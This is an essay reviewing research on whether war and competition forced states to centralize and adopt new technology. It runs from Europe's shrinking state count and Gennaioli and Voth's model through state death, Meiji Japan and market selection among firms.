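Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918, a net loss of about 5 percent a decade. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives figures of up to 500 states in 1500 and 30 four centuries later. The estimates for 1500 differ partly because scholars disagree about what to count. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, can be counted as one state or several hundred.

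Scott Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), replaced the rough counts with data on every European state between 1100 and 1790. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could tax, and it didn't share an executive with another territory. The free cities and prince-bishoprics of the Holy Roman Empire therefore count separately. There were 263 states in 1490 and still 215 in 1790, a net loss of less than 1 percent a decade in the period when gunpowder warfare is supposed to have eliminated them. Most of the decline came later. In 1803, under French pressure, the larger German princes absorbed nearly all the church territories and most of the free cities.

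Abramson also found that the typical state stayed small throughout the military revolution, and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. He thinks money explains this. Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire a colonel and his regiment as easily as a king could, and in the fifteenth century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. In his account, small states formed where trade revived and towns grew, and large ones where towns were scarce.

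Towns may also have grown because they were independent, so Abramson needed a cause of urban growth that was unrelated to politics. He used chance variations in climate that made some places better at growing wheat and so at feeding a town. Small independent states formed where the climate favored towns. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, though good harvests could also have affected politics in other ways, such as by feeding an army.

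Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, used Abramson's borders and came to a different conclusion, because they measured how much land each state held instead of how large the typical state was. Their index of territorial concentration is the chance that two points picked at random in Europe lie in the same state:

*concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …*,

where each *s* is one state's share of the total area. The index rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. If all states were the same size, that would be a fall from eleven states to about four.

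Both findings can be true. Suppose a continent has a hundred equal states and one of them conquers thirty others. Seventy states are left and the typical one is as small as before, but the index has risen from 0.01 to 0.10. Something like this happened in Europe, where most states stayed small while much of the land passed to a few large ones.

### How much of the growth came from war

Concentration could have risen for reasons other than war, so Cederman and colleagues matched the border changes with a list of 346 interstate wars between 1490 and 1790. They counted a gain as war-related only if the winner and the loser of the territory had just fought on opposite sides. By this measure, Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war. The Habsburgs inherited much of their early empire and later conquered a great deal from the Ottomans. France gained slightly more land in peace than in war after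 1490. The method probably understates the role of force, because it counts a province that a weak ruler gave up under threat as a peaceful gain.

*War Did Make States* finds that, across war and peace together, doubling a state's territory went with a 19 percent higher rate of disappearance, so Abramson was right that large states were in more danger overall. In peacetime the rate was 27 percent higher, probably because kingdoms merged when their ruling families married, but in wartime it was about 8 percent lower. The same estimates imply that being at war multiplied the rate of disappearance by about seven for a state of 1,000 square kilometers and made no difference for one of 70,000, roughly the size of today's Republic of Ireland.

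They also tested whether past conquests lead to further ones, using more than three million observations of pairs of states. When they compared each pair with itself over time, states that had conquered more in the past gained more in their next war, while past conquests made almost no difference in peacetime. The evidence is weaker for individual states, where the effect of past conquests shrank by two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero once the statistical model allowed for lasting differences between states. Some states may have kept winning because of their location or rulers, rather than because one conquest helped bring about the next.

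This is fairly good evidence of selection by size, but a bishop who ruled 1,000 square kilometers had not chosen to have a small state. Maps don't show how each state taxed and governed itself, so we can't use them to determine whether war eliminated the states that refused to centralize. A king could also double his territory without centralizing anything, because many conquered provinces kept their own laws and assemblies for generations.

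Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* describes data on 2,206 European cities between 800 and 1850, in which the average state with at least one city lasted less than a century. Rulers might well have worried about the future of their dynasties, but they had to fear inheritance disputes and revolts as well as foreign armies.

### When the threat of war makes rulers centralize

War was common in medieval Europe too, but it seldom produced strong central governments. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) attributes the difference to how strongly money affects who wins. If money matters little, a ruler who builds a rich state mainly gives rivals more to gain by attacking him.

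In their model, local noblemen keep the taxes of their districts until the ruler takes the districts over. He starts with the districts that resist least, so each additional one costs more to take over. Raising revenue *R* costs him *cR²*, where *c* is higher in a country with deep internal divisions. He collects the revenue twice, so in peace he has *2R − cR²* to spend, and he maximizes this amount by stopping at *R = 1/c*.

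Now add a neighbor with revenue *R′* and a probability *θ* of war. In a war each ruler spends his first revenue on fighting, and the winner then takes the second revenue of both. If *p* is the ruler's chance of winning, he expects

*θp(R + R′) + (1 − θ)2R − cR²*.

In the simplest version *p* depends on the difference in revenue, *p = ½ + λ(R − R′)*, where *λ* measures how much money matters. The ruler stops centralizing when a little more revenue gains him nothing:

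*θ[λ(R + R′) + p] + 2(1 − θ) = 2cR*.

Substituting for *p* and solving gives

*R = (1 − ¾θ) / (c − θλ)*,

which is more than the peacetime *1/c* only if *λ* is greater than *¾c*. The threshold is higher in a divided country, so a given military technology can push one ruler to centralize and discourage his neighbor from doing so.

Suppose Alder, the more cohesive state, raises 100 in peacetime, and Birch, where centralizing costs 10 percent more, raises 91. The chance of war is 50 percent. The table shows what each ruler does as money becomes more decisive in war.

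| Gain in the chance of winning from a revenue lead of 10 | Alder's revenue | Birch's revenue | Alder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 91 | – |
| 4 points | 78 | 69 | 53% |
| 8 points | 104 | 89 | 62% |
| 9 points | 114 | 96 | 66% |

When a lead of 10 adds only 4 points, the threat of war weakens both states. When it adds 8 points, Alder's ruler centralizes more than he would have in peace, and Birch's ruler centralizes less because much of what he builds will probably go to Alder. When it adds 9, both centralize. Gennaioli and Voth also consider a case in which the cohesive state is much better at fighting too. In that case, the divided state's revenue falls further as money becomes more important.

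So the same danger compels some rulers to centralize and not others, and those who don't may be in the most danger. In Poland, any member of the assembly of nobles could block a reform. Polish revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 percent of it in 1780, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. Someone who knew only that Poland had not centralized might have wrongly concluded that it was under little pressure.

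The model probably overstates how readily rulers would give up, because it assumes they care only about revenue. The assembly in the original example of Birch valued independence for its own sake, and would have made large sacrifices for a small improvement in its chances. A king who expected to lose his throne might do the same.

In this model, a ruler whose power is limited can also centralize taxation. Suppose a nobleman collects 10 from his district, and the crown could collect 15 because uniform taxes are better for trade. If he can count on receiving two thirds of the crown's revenue from the district, he still gets 10 and has no reason to resist. Rulers who accept limits on their own share can therefore centralize with less resistance, which may partly explain why Britain's parliament and its tax offices grew together.

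### What the battles and tax records show

Gennaioli and Voth compared the tax revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to find out whether money became more decisive. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. Afterward, it usually won, and it won more often when its revenue advantage was larger.

The statistical evidence for a change is weak. The estimated effect of revenue rises from 0.45 before 1650 to 0.62 afterward, but the first estimate is based on only 38 battles and the second falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between them could easily be due to chance.

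The estimated effect is also smaller than the model requires. In the contest formula used earlier, the later estimate gives an *m* of about 1, so a state with twice its enemy's revenue would win two battles in three. Under that formula, the threat of war makes two equally cohesive rulers centralize only if *m* is above 3, which would mean the same state won more than eight battles in nine. A war usually includes several battles, which favors the richer side, but even in a best-of-seven series that state would win only 83 percent of the time. Either money mattered more in long wars than the results of single battles suggest, or rulers had reasons to centralize that the model leaves out.

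The tax records support the claim that states diverged. Gennaioli and Voth measure taxes per person in days of an urban worker's wages, to allow for some countries being richer than others. In England the figure rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. They class a country as divided if it was large, ethnically mixed, or made up of many territories that had been separate states in 1300. After 1650, taxes fell in a third of the fifty-year periods in divided countries and an eighth of those in cohesive ones. Before 1650, they fell in an eighth of the periods in divided countries and none of those in cohesive ones.

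In periods when money mattered more on the battlefield, cohesive states raised their taxes more than twice as much as divided ones did. Divided states also raised theirs on average, so they usually fell behind rather than giving up. These results come from 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not proving what caused them.

They come closest to a causal test when they use wars among a country's neighbors to predict its own. A government can't easily choose its neighbors' wars, so this should separate the effect of war on taxes from the effect of full treasuries on the decision to fight. The estimated effect of war on taxation triples, but neighbors' wars predict a country's own wars only weakly, so the true size of the effect remains uncertain. The method also usefully captures the effect of fearing war, since a king may raise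 taxes because he sees armies across his border.

### Bishops, marriages and borders

In *Sacred Foundations* (2023), the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that the medieval church shaped European states before gunpowder did. Popes who feared the Holy Roman emperors supported princes and cities against them, which helped keep Germany and Italy divided. Elsewhere, kings copied the church's courts, written records and methods of taxation, and hired clergymen to run them. These kings had rivals, but their model was the best administration they knew of rather than an army that had beaten them.

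Her argument and the bellicist theory can both be right. Gennaioli and Voth assume that some countries were already more divided than others when money began to determine who won wars. If popes helped cause those divisions, they are part of the reason England could respond to the threat of war more easily than the emperor could.

Other scholars point to inheritance. *New Perspectives on State Formation* (Dincecco 2023) reviews Grzymala-Busse's book together with one on royal succession. When the eldest son inherited everything, a kingdom no longer broke up at each king's death, and marriages could join it to another. The historian Sverre Bagge counts fifteen European kingdoms in about 1200. Seven were left in 1648, and most of the others had disappeared through marriage and inheritance. Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages were part of the peace treaties that ended wars,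 so the bride's dowry might reflect who had won.

Rulers may also have had a common interest in limiting competition. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) compares the system of territorial states to a cartel, in which firms divide up a market to keep prices high. If rulers recognize each other's borders, they stop competing to govern the same people, and all of them can charge higher taxes. A central government's authority inside its borders could then come partly from rivals agreeing not to compete.

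### War without strong states

The theory has fit the evidence least well outside Europe. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists conditions that scholars have added to explain why: rivalry builds states only if the government already has some capacity, land is valuable enough to fight over, society is cohesive enough to share the cost, or money can determine who wins.

Jeffrey Herbst argues in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that land in Africa was plentiful and people were scarce. A ruler gained little by conquering empty territory, and people he taxed too heavily could move away. After independence, African governments accepted the colonial borders, so few had to fear conquest, and weak states survived. Some precolonial African states did build up their finances through war, however. Mark Dincecco, James Fenske and Massimiliano Onorato find that war in Africa was associated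 with a greater ability to tax, but also with more internal conflict. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argue that Korea and Japan built centralized governments in the first millennium by emulating China, with little pressure from war.

Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that Latin America's wars were too rare and too limited to build strong states. Governments paid for these wars with foreign loans and customs duties, which a few officials in the ports could collect, and so avoided a conflict with landowners over taxes. Didac Queralt extended the point about loans to the rest of the world in *Pawned States* (2022). In the nineteenth century even a weak government could often borrow in London. If it later defaulted, it might settle with its creditors by handing over a railway or a source of customs revenue, and never build the tax offices that Tilly's cycle requires. Governments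 that went to war when foreign lending had stopped had to tax their own people, and their successors could still tax more effectively generations later.

Queralt's finding is consistent with the case of Britain, where Parliament set aside taxes to pay the interest on its loans. But it means that a government can meet a military threat without changing its own administration much, if someone abroad will pay.

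Luis Schenoni has tried to bring Latin America back into the theory. In *Beyond Colonialism* (2025), which introduces his book *Bringing War Back In*, he argues that who won matters more than how often countries fought. Victory gave prestige to the politicians who had built up the army and the treasury, and their institutions lasted. After a defeat, their opponents could blame them and cut the state back. Historians can trace the effects of defeat more easily in Latin America, where the losing states usually survived, than in Europe, where they often disappeared.

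In an earlier article, Schenoni compared winners and losers of wars between 1865 and 1913 and found that state capacity developed differently after a victory than after a defeat. One of his main cases is the War of the Pacific (1879–1883), in which Chile beat Peru and Bolivia. But Chile also took over their nitrate deposits, and taxes on nitrate exports soon paid for much of its government, so it is hard to say how much of its later strength came from victory and how much from the nitrates.

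Waltz's account of emulation would lead us to expect a state to grow stronger after a defeat, since the loser should copy the winner. If Schenoni is right, defeat can instead leave the state weaker, because it can take away the political support a government would need to copy the winner.

Scholars still disagree about how widely the theory applies. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State* calls it uncontested for Europe, but Abramson and Grzymala-Busse contest it. Cederman and colleagues make a more limited claim, that war did much to enlarge Europe's states before the twentieth century. They think trade, religion and dynasties were mostly complementary causes, and they warn against applying the theory to today's Europe. Their index of concentration was above 0.3 for most of the nineteenth century but had fallen to 0.17, lower than in 1790, by the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken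 up.

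## What happened to states that fell behind

The risk of falling behind depends partly on how often states disappeared. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines *state death* as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, losing half its provinces does not amount to a country's death. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, however, count as violent state deaths even though the borders did not change.

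### Death rates since 1816

From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared about every three years, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. If there were around 65 states at any time, each had about a 5 percent chance of disappearing per decade, the same as Alder and Birch before either had the new weapon. About a quarter of all states died violently during those years. Fazal also notes in *State Death* that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, but that figure includes states that joined larger ones peacefully.

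These rates depend on which states a scholar counts. Our World in Data's *Sovereign state* describes a register by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths that includes many states missing from other lists. They count any country that has at least 10,000 people, controls much of its territory, runs its own foreign relations and is recognized by its peers. Asian Review of Books' discussion of their book on non-Western states mentions Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863). Leaving out such states makes the nineteenth century outside Europe look less dangerous than it was.

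If conquest mainly removed states that had failed to modernize, weak states should have died much more often than strong ones. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. These findings are evidence against the idea that conquest mainly weeded out states that failed to modernize, but they aren't decisive, because the usual measures of power count people, soldiers and steel, which are a poor guide to whether an army had modern rifles.

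Diplomatic standing also made a difference. Britain signed treaties with the Indian states of Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there. According to Fazal, this kind of omission often came before an invasion. Adopting modern weapons and training did not save Punjab. From 1822 its ruler, Ranjit Singh, hired veterans of Napoleon's army to drill his infantry, and his foundries made modern guns. Britain annexed the country in 1849, ten years after his death, following two hard wars and a series of murders over the succession.

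About half the states that lost their independence by force after 1816 later regained it. But they seldom restored their old armies and constitutions, so conquest may have ended a way of governing even where it didn't permanently end the state.

### Poland

Poland was both weak and a buffer state, so it is hard to say which destroyed it. Its neighbors also helped keep it weak. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to protect Poland's elective monarchy and the nobles' veto over reform. In 1772 they and Austria took almost a third of its territory.

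The Poles then tried to catch up. An assembly that met from 1788 voted to raise an army of 100,000, and in May 1791 it passed a constitution that abolished the veto and made the throne hereditary. Russia invaded a year later, with the help of Polish nobles who opposed the reforms. Russia and Prussia took more land in 1793, and after a failed uprising the three powers divided the rest in 1795. The reformers had understood the danger and chosen a sensible remedy, but their neighbors attacked before it could work.

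Starting to reform can therefore increase the danger to a state that is far behind. Suppose Birch needs a decade to build its new army, and Alder is more likely to attack once it sees the work begin. Birch's risk rises from 40 to 60 percent in that decade, then falls to 5 percent in each later decade. Birch would then have a 36 percent chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 22 percent if it never reformed. But its chance of lasting the first ten years would fall from 60 to 40 percent, and a frightened government might not look further ahead.

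### Conquest after 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then had an interest in enforcing. She also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade, which gave countries access to each other's resources without war. Secure borders left some rulers free to neglect their states. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbors out.

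Other scholars doubt that the norm did this. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies recognized. Governments increasingly picked small places with few people and no garrison, took them quickly and tried to avoid a war. Altman concludes that something restrains governments from starting wars but not from taking land. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) covers only the developing world and does not reproduce the finding that sovereign states there became less likely to die after 1945.

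If Altman is right, a state that falls behind today is more likely to lose an island than its independence, which is a much weaker reason to reorganize a whole country. But the danger may be growing. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, says the norm against conquest is crumbling and treats Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as its worst recent violation. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, argue that President Trump's threats to take territory are undermining a prohibition that dates from 1928. In January 2026, after Trump had removed Venezuela's president and while he was considering a takeover of Greenland, the law professor MJ Durkee warned in WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* (2026) that small states lose the most protection when powerful ones ignore the rule. In May, Moore (2026) wrote in *The world order has changed. Now comes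 the hard part* that it had become commonplace to say the rules-based order was dead.

These are mostly judgments about a few events and a lot of rhetoric. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, compared them with the state of the world's borders. He estimates that 80 percent of neighboring pairs of states either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 percent, or 24 pairs, have a live dispute in which one side has threatened or used force in the past twenty years. Schultz expects trouble mainly along borders that states already contest. He also points out that how long conquest stays rare depends on why it became rare. If the reason is that wealth no longer depends on land, conquest should stay rare without American enforcement, but it may not if the reasons are American leadership, open trade and the norm against conquest, which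 are all now under strain.

### Japan from the matchlock to the Meiji reforms

Japan is the best-known case of a country that seemed to give up an effective weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war between regional lords. Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them, and by the 1570s the leading warlords had thousands. Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, who led the country's unification in turn, all relied on armies with many gunners. Ieyasu won the decisive battle in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. After his forces destroyed his last serious rivals in 1615, Japan was at peace for most of the next 250 years.

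Japan's unification left the regional lords with some power. The Tokugawa shoguns made them spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, but let about 260 of them collect their own taxes and keep their own officials and soldiers.

Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then deliberately returned to the sword. In his account, the shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in a few places, required official permission for each order and gradually bought fewer guns. Perrin thought Japan could do this safely because the islands were hard to invade, and that its large warrior class disliked guns because a peasant could use one to kill a skilled swordsman.

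Historians of Japan have since rejected much of this account. The shoguns regulated guns but never abolished them, and the lords kept theirs in storage. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes villages with many guns, which farmers used to protect their crops from wild animals. A simpler explanation for why Japanese guns changed so little is that hardly anyone was fighting, so there was little reason to pay for better ones.

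Allan Dafoe treats Japan as evidence for his thesis that competition drives adoption. The Japanese could neglect guns while no rival could punish them for it, and they quickly adopted modern weapons when rivals arrived. His argument holds even if Perrin's critics are right, because on either account gunmaking stagnated during the peace and revived under threat. But if the critics are right, Japan's ruling class did not want to be rid of guns, and the case is evidence only that rulers don't improve weapons they don't need. It is also weak evidence about restraint between equals, since the Tokugawa had ended the competition by defeating everyone else.

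Japanese officials began to worry about foreign attack before any foreign fleet threatened their capital. Britain's victory over China in 1842 alarmed them, and that year the shogunate withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships. By the early 1850s the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch manual. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought four warships into the bay below the capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger squadron and got a treaty. Further treaties in 1858 exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and led to tight limits on Japan's tariffs.

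Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains in southwestern Japan, fired on foreign ships. The British navy bombarded Satsuma's main town in 1863, and ships from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal batteries in 1864. Both domains responded by buying Western rifles, and they led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. Both rivalry within Japan and the threat from abroad therefore drove the adoption of Western weapons.

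The new government, ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor, abolished the domains in 1871. It introduced conscription and a uniform land tax in 1873, and ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai in 1876. Conscripts put down a samurai revolt in 1877. Most of the reformers were samurai abolishing the privileges of their own class, although many gained high office. Few governments have left clearer evidence that they centralized because they feared the consequences of not doing so. Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Its constitution of 1889 created an elected house that could block budget increases, but only about 1 percent of the population could vote for it.

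### Five other threatened governments

Historians call this kind of reform *defensive modernization*, in which a threatened state copies its rivals' weapons and institutions to avoid conquest. Other governments tried it in the nineteenth century, with very different results.

| | Main threats | Reforms | Centralization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | Britain, France, Russia, Japan, civil war | Arsenals and steam warships from the 1860s | Low; provincial governors ran the new forces | Lost wars and land; dynasty fell in 1912, China survived |
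| Ottoman Empire | Russia, revolts in the Balkans | New army from 1826, then new laws and ministries | Rising, but uneven | Lost land for a century; broke up after the First World War |
| Egypt | The Ottoman sultan, then Europe's powers | Conscript army, state factories | High from the 1820s | Britain occupied it in 1882 |
| Siam | Britain and France | Salaried provincial officials, conscription | High by 1910 | Gave up outlying lands, stayed independent |
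| Ethiopia | Egypt, then Italy | Imported rifles and artillery | Low; regional lords brought most of the troops | Beat Italy in 1896; under Italian rule from 1936 to 1941 |

All five adopted Western weapons, but the more centralized states were not always the ones that survived. Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt from 1805 as the sultan's nominal subordinate, killed off the old military elite, drafted peasants and took control of the main crops. His army twice routed the sultan's. The European powers then made him give up most of his conquests and limit his army to 18,000 men. His successors borrowed so heavily in Europe that they could not pay their debts in 1876, and British troops arrived six years later.

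Ethiopia kept its independence with a much looser government. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles wherever he could, including from Italy, and in 1896 he and his regional lords brought about 100,000 men to Adwa against fewer than 20,000 on the Italian side. Menelik could hand out rifles without building a modern state, but his successors could not get an air force that way. In 1935 Italy attacked with hundreds of aircraft and poison gas.

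In China, dispersed control weakened the country's defenses. When a French squadron destroyed the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, the northern fleet stayed away because it answered to a different official, who had his own enemies to worry about. But centralizing was also dangerous for the dynasty. After 1901 the court built modern army units on a national plan, and in 1911 some of those units started the revolution that ended its rule. The Ottoman sultan Selim III faced the same problem after he founded a Western-style army in the 1790s. The janissaries saw it as a threat and overthrew him in 1807. Competition may push a state toward reform while its ruler has good reason to resist, because reform could bring him down long before a foreign army does.

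Allies and rivals sometimes mattered more than reform. Britain and France fought on the Ottoman side against Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–1856. Siam was a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina, and Fazal found that buffer states were at greater risk than others. It survived partly because Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave its central river basin alone. King Chulalongkorn was replacing hereditary local rulers with salaried officials in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much his reforms helped Siam survive.

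### The cost of copying

João Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) compares military emulation in Chile, Argentina and Brazil between 1870 and 1930. Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to retrain its army in 1885. It expected both countries to seek revenge and was also worried about Argentina. Argentina, in a border dispute with Chile, brought in German instructors too, and both countries had conscription by 1901. Brazil faced less danger and reformed more slowly. It hired French instructors after Germany's defeat in 1918.

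Resende-Santos takes this as support for Waltz, since the countries copied proven winners and copied most when they felt most threatened. The timing fits well, particularly because Chile reformed after a victory, when it had no defeat to excuse. But German arms makers were also eager to sell, and Chilean soldiers adopted the German helmet and the goose step, which would not have helped them fight. Governments seem to have copied for both safety and show. The new army did not reliably strengthen Chile's president. In the civil war of 1891, Körner sided with Congress, which won.

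In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz distinguishes the money needed to adopt a new way of fighting from the reorganization needed. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but a state can add them without rebuilding the rest of its armed forces. Aircraft carriers are also expensive, and a navy that adopts them has to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Britain built the first carriers, but few navies ever learned to use them in large fleet battles. Old and successful forces can find such changes harder than newcomers do, because their senior officers rose by mastering the previous methods.

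A weapon can therefore give its owner a great advantage and still spread to only a few countries. Horowitz expects the others to look for allies, find cheaper ways to counter the weapon or stay out of the contest. Most states never adopted carriers, but that doesn't mean they felt no pressure to, since many could not have done so however much they spent.

### Two hundred years of technology adoption

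Milner and Solstad tested how competition affects the adoption of technology in general. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, and measured how fast the number of units per person grew each year. They wanted to know why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some decades and slowly in others, rather than why one country adopts faster than another.

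Their answer is that adoption speeds up when power is spread among many states. For each state they take its average share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. If *s* is a state's share and *n* the number of states, then

*concentration = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]*.

The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. With 100 states, it is about 0.23 if four hold 12 percent each and the others share the rest equally, and about 0.34 if two hold 25 percent each. The actual index has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

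A fall in the index from 0.28 to 0.24 is associated with faster growth in technology use, 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26. At the faster rate, a country's use per person would grow by about 72 percent over ten years instead of 52. The effect is about a fifth larger when Milner and Solstad leave out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. Countries also adopt technology faster as they become more democratic, which fits poorly with the idea that a government has to override its public to keep up.

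The main estimate uses more than 82,000 observations, but concentration has only one worldwide value per year. The evidence about its effect therefore comes from 188 years, during which many other things changed. Milner and Solstad repeated the test on yearly world averages and got a similar result. They also found that changes in concentration helped predict later adoption, while adoption did not help predict later concentration. They say this shows which changed first but does not establish cause.

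Dispersed power might also speed adoption for reasons other than fear. More countries then have technology to sell, and they find it harder to agree to withhold it. Buyers might adopt faster because they have more sellers to choose from. The index can also miss intense rivalry between two dominant states, as in the Cold War, because it is high when two states hold most of the world's power.

Milner and Solstad use Sweden's railways to show how fear of war could lead a state to adopt a technology. By 1853 Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and other opponents said that trains might spread cholera. Private promoters had failed to raise the money. The Crimean War broke out that October, weeks before a new session. Parliament soon voted for large public investment, and Johan August Gripenstedt,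 later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, but the war made them care more about defense.

This is good evidence of anticipatory adaptation, since nobody had attacked Sweden. It is weaker evidence for the index, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By the article's own estimate, a fall of that size should raise the growth of technology use by less than half a percentage point a year. That is too little to explain a reversal after 25 years of refusals, and a nearby war between great powers is a better explanation. Sweden gave a navy colonel sweeping authority to plan and build the main lines, but parliament kept its control over taxes. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railways.

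## Whether markets force firms to adopt

About half of new American businesses close within five years. Firms fail much more often than states do, so we might expect competition to force adoption most clearly among firms. However, Dafoe expects regulated markets to leave more choice than war does.

### How a cheaper method spreads

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx gives an example of how one owner's improvement affects the rest of a trade. A worker makes 12 articles a day, which sell for a shilling (12 pence) each. The materials for each article cost sixpence and the day's wage is five shillings, so the owner makes a profit of one shilling a day. Then one owner finds a way to get 24 articles from the same day's work. To sell twice as many, he cuts the price to tenpence, and his profit still rises to three shillings a day.

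A rival who must match that price with the old method takes in ten shillings a day, spends eleven and loses one, so he has to switch or close. Once every owner has switched, competition brings the price down to ninepence, and each clears one shilling a day, as before. Like Alder and Birch, they have all paid for a change that gave none of them a lasting advantage. But their customers now pay a quarter less, so compulsion in a market can benefit the public in a way that an arms race usually doesn't.

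Marx thought the same pressure explained why factory owners worked children so hard, whatever their personal feelings. Twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked in 1863 for a law to limit working hours. They deplored the conditions but said no agreement among manufacturers could end them. In Blackburn, cotton manufacturers did agree to shorten hours until November 1871. According to Marx, the richer ones used the fall in output to expand at the expense of small employers, who then offered their workers money to campaign for a nine-hour day.

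The potters' petition is fairly good evidence of compulsion, since the potters were asking Parliament to restrict their own businesses too. But owners can exaggerate how little choice they have. In 1833 silk manufacturers won an exemption from limits on children's hours by saying the limits would stop their works. A later investigation found that their pretext was false. The English cotton trade was at its height in 1860, even though its mills had to obey the Factory Acts and Prussian mill hands worked at least ten hours a week longer.

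### Surviving without the highest profit

Marx's owners know what their rivals charge and respond to it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed that a market can favor some methods even if owners choose among them at random. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago by different roads, only one of which has gas stations. After a while the only travelers still moving are on that road, though none of them knew which to take.

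Alchian argues that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, and one of them will come first "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm can therefore decline a useful technology as long as its rivals do too, or as long as another advantage keeps it profitable.

Alchian also warned against treating long survival as proof of good judgment. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and the player ahead in each has led the whole time by luck alone.

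In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms behave as if they maximized their expected returns, because those that do so, even by accident, prosper and expand while the others lose resources. If he was right, an owner who turned down a profitable technology would eventually have to adopt it or leave the market.

Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) asked what would have to be true for this to happen. If a firm succeeds by accident, its rivals may not know what to copy, and the firm may not repeat the right decision when conditions change. Firms that do badly can also survive where competition is weak. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) observes that economists still often cite Friedman's essay, while Winter's critique is less well known.

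Winter later worked with Richard Nelson on a model in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. If prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, the firms that maximize profit grow fastest and come to dominate. But this can take a long time. Suppose firms with a new technology earn 10 percent a year on their capital, firms without it earn 8 percent, and all of them reinvest everything. If each group starts with half the industry's capital, the adopters have 55 percent after ten years and 71 percent after fifty, though the firms without the technology also keep growing throughout.

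When prices can change, the pressure may be much stronger, as it was for the rival in Marx's example who faced a price of tenpence. It may also favor the wrong firms. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) explain that prices can affect which firms are more profitable, and that prices depend on how much capital each kind of firm has. The industry may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. They also describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which the policy that maximizes a firm's expected profit differs from the one that gives it the best chance of surviving. Owners who maximize expected dividends leave only a limited reserve in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it.

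Investors can speed up selection or delay it. A badly run company can't raise money and may never open if investors judge it correctly, but overly optimistic investors can keep it going for as long as their own money lasts. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews further reasons why weak firms survive, including an early foothold in the market and the protection that size gives large organizations.

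### How far behind a firm can be

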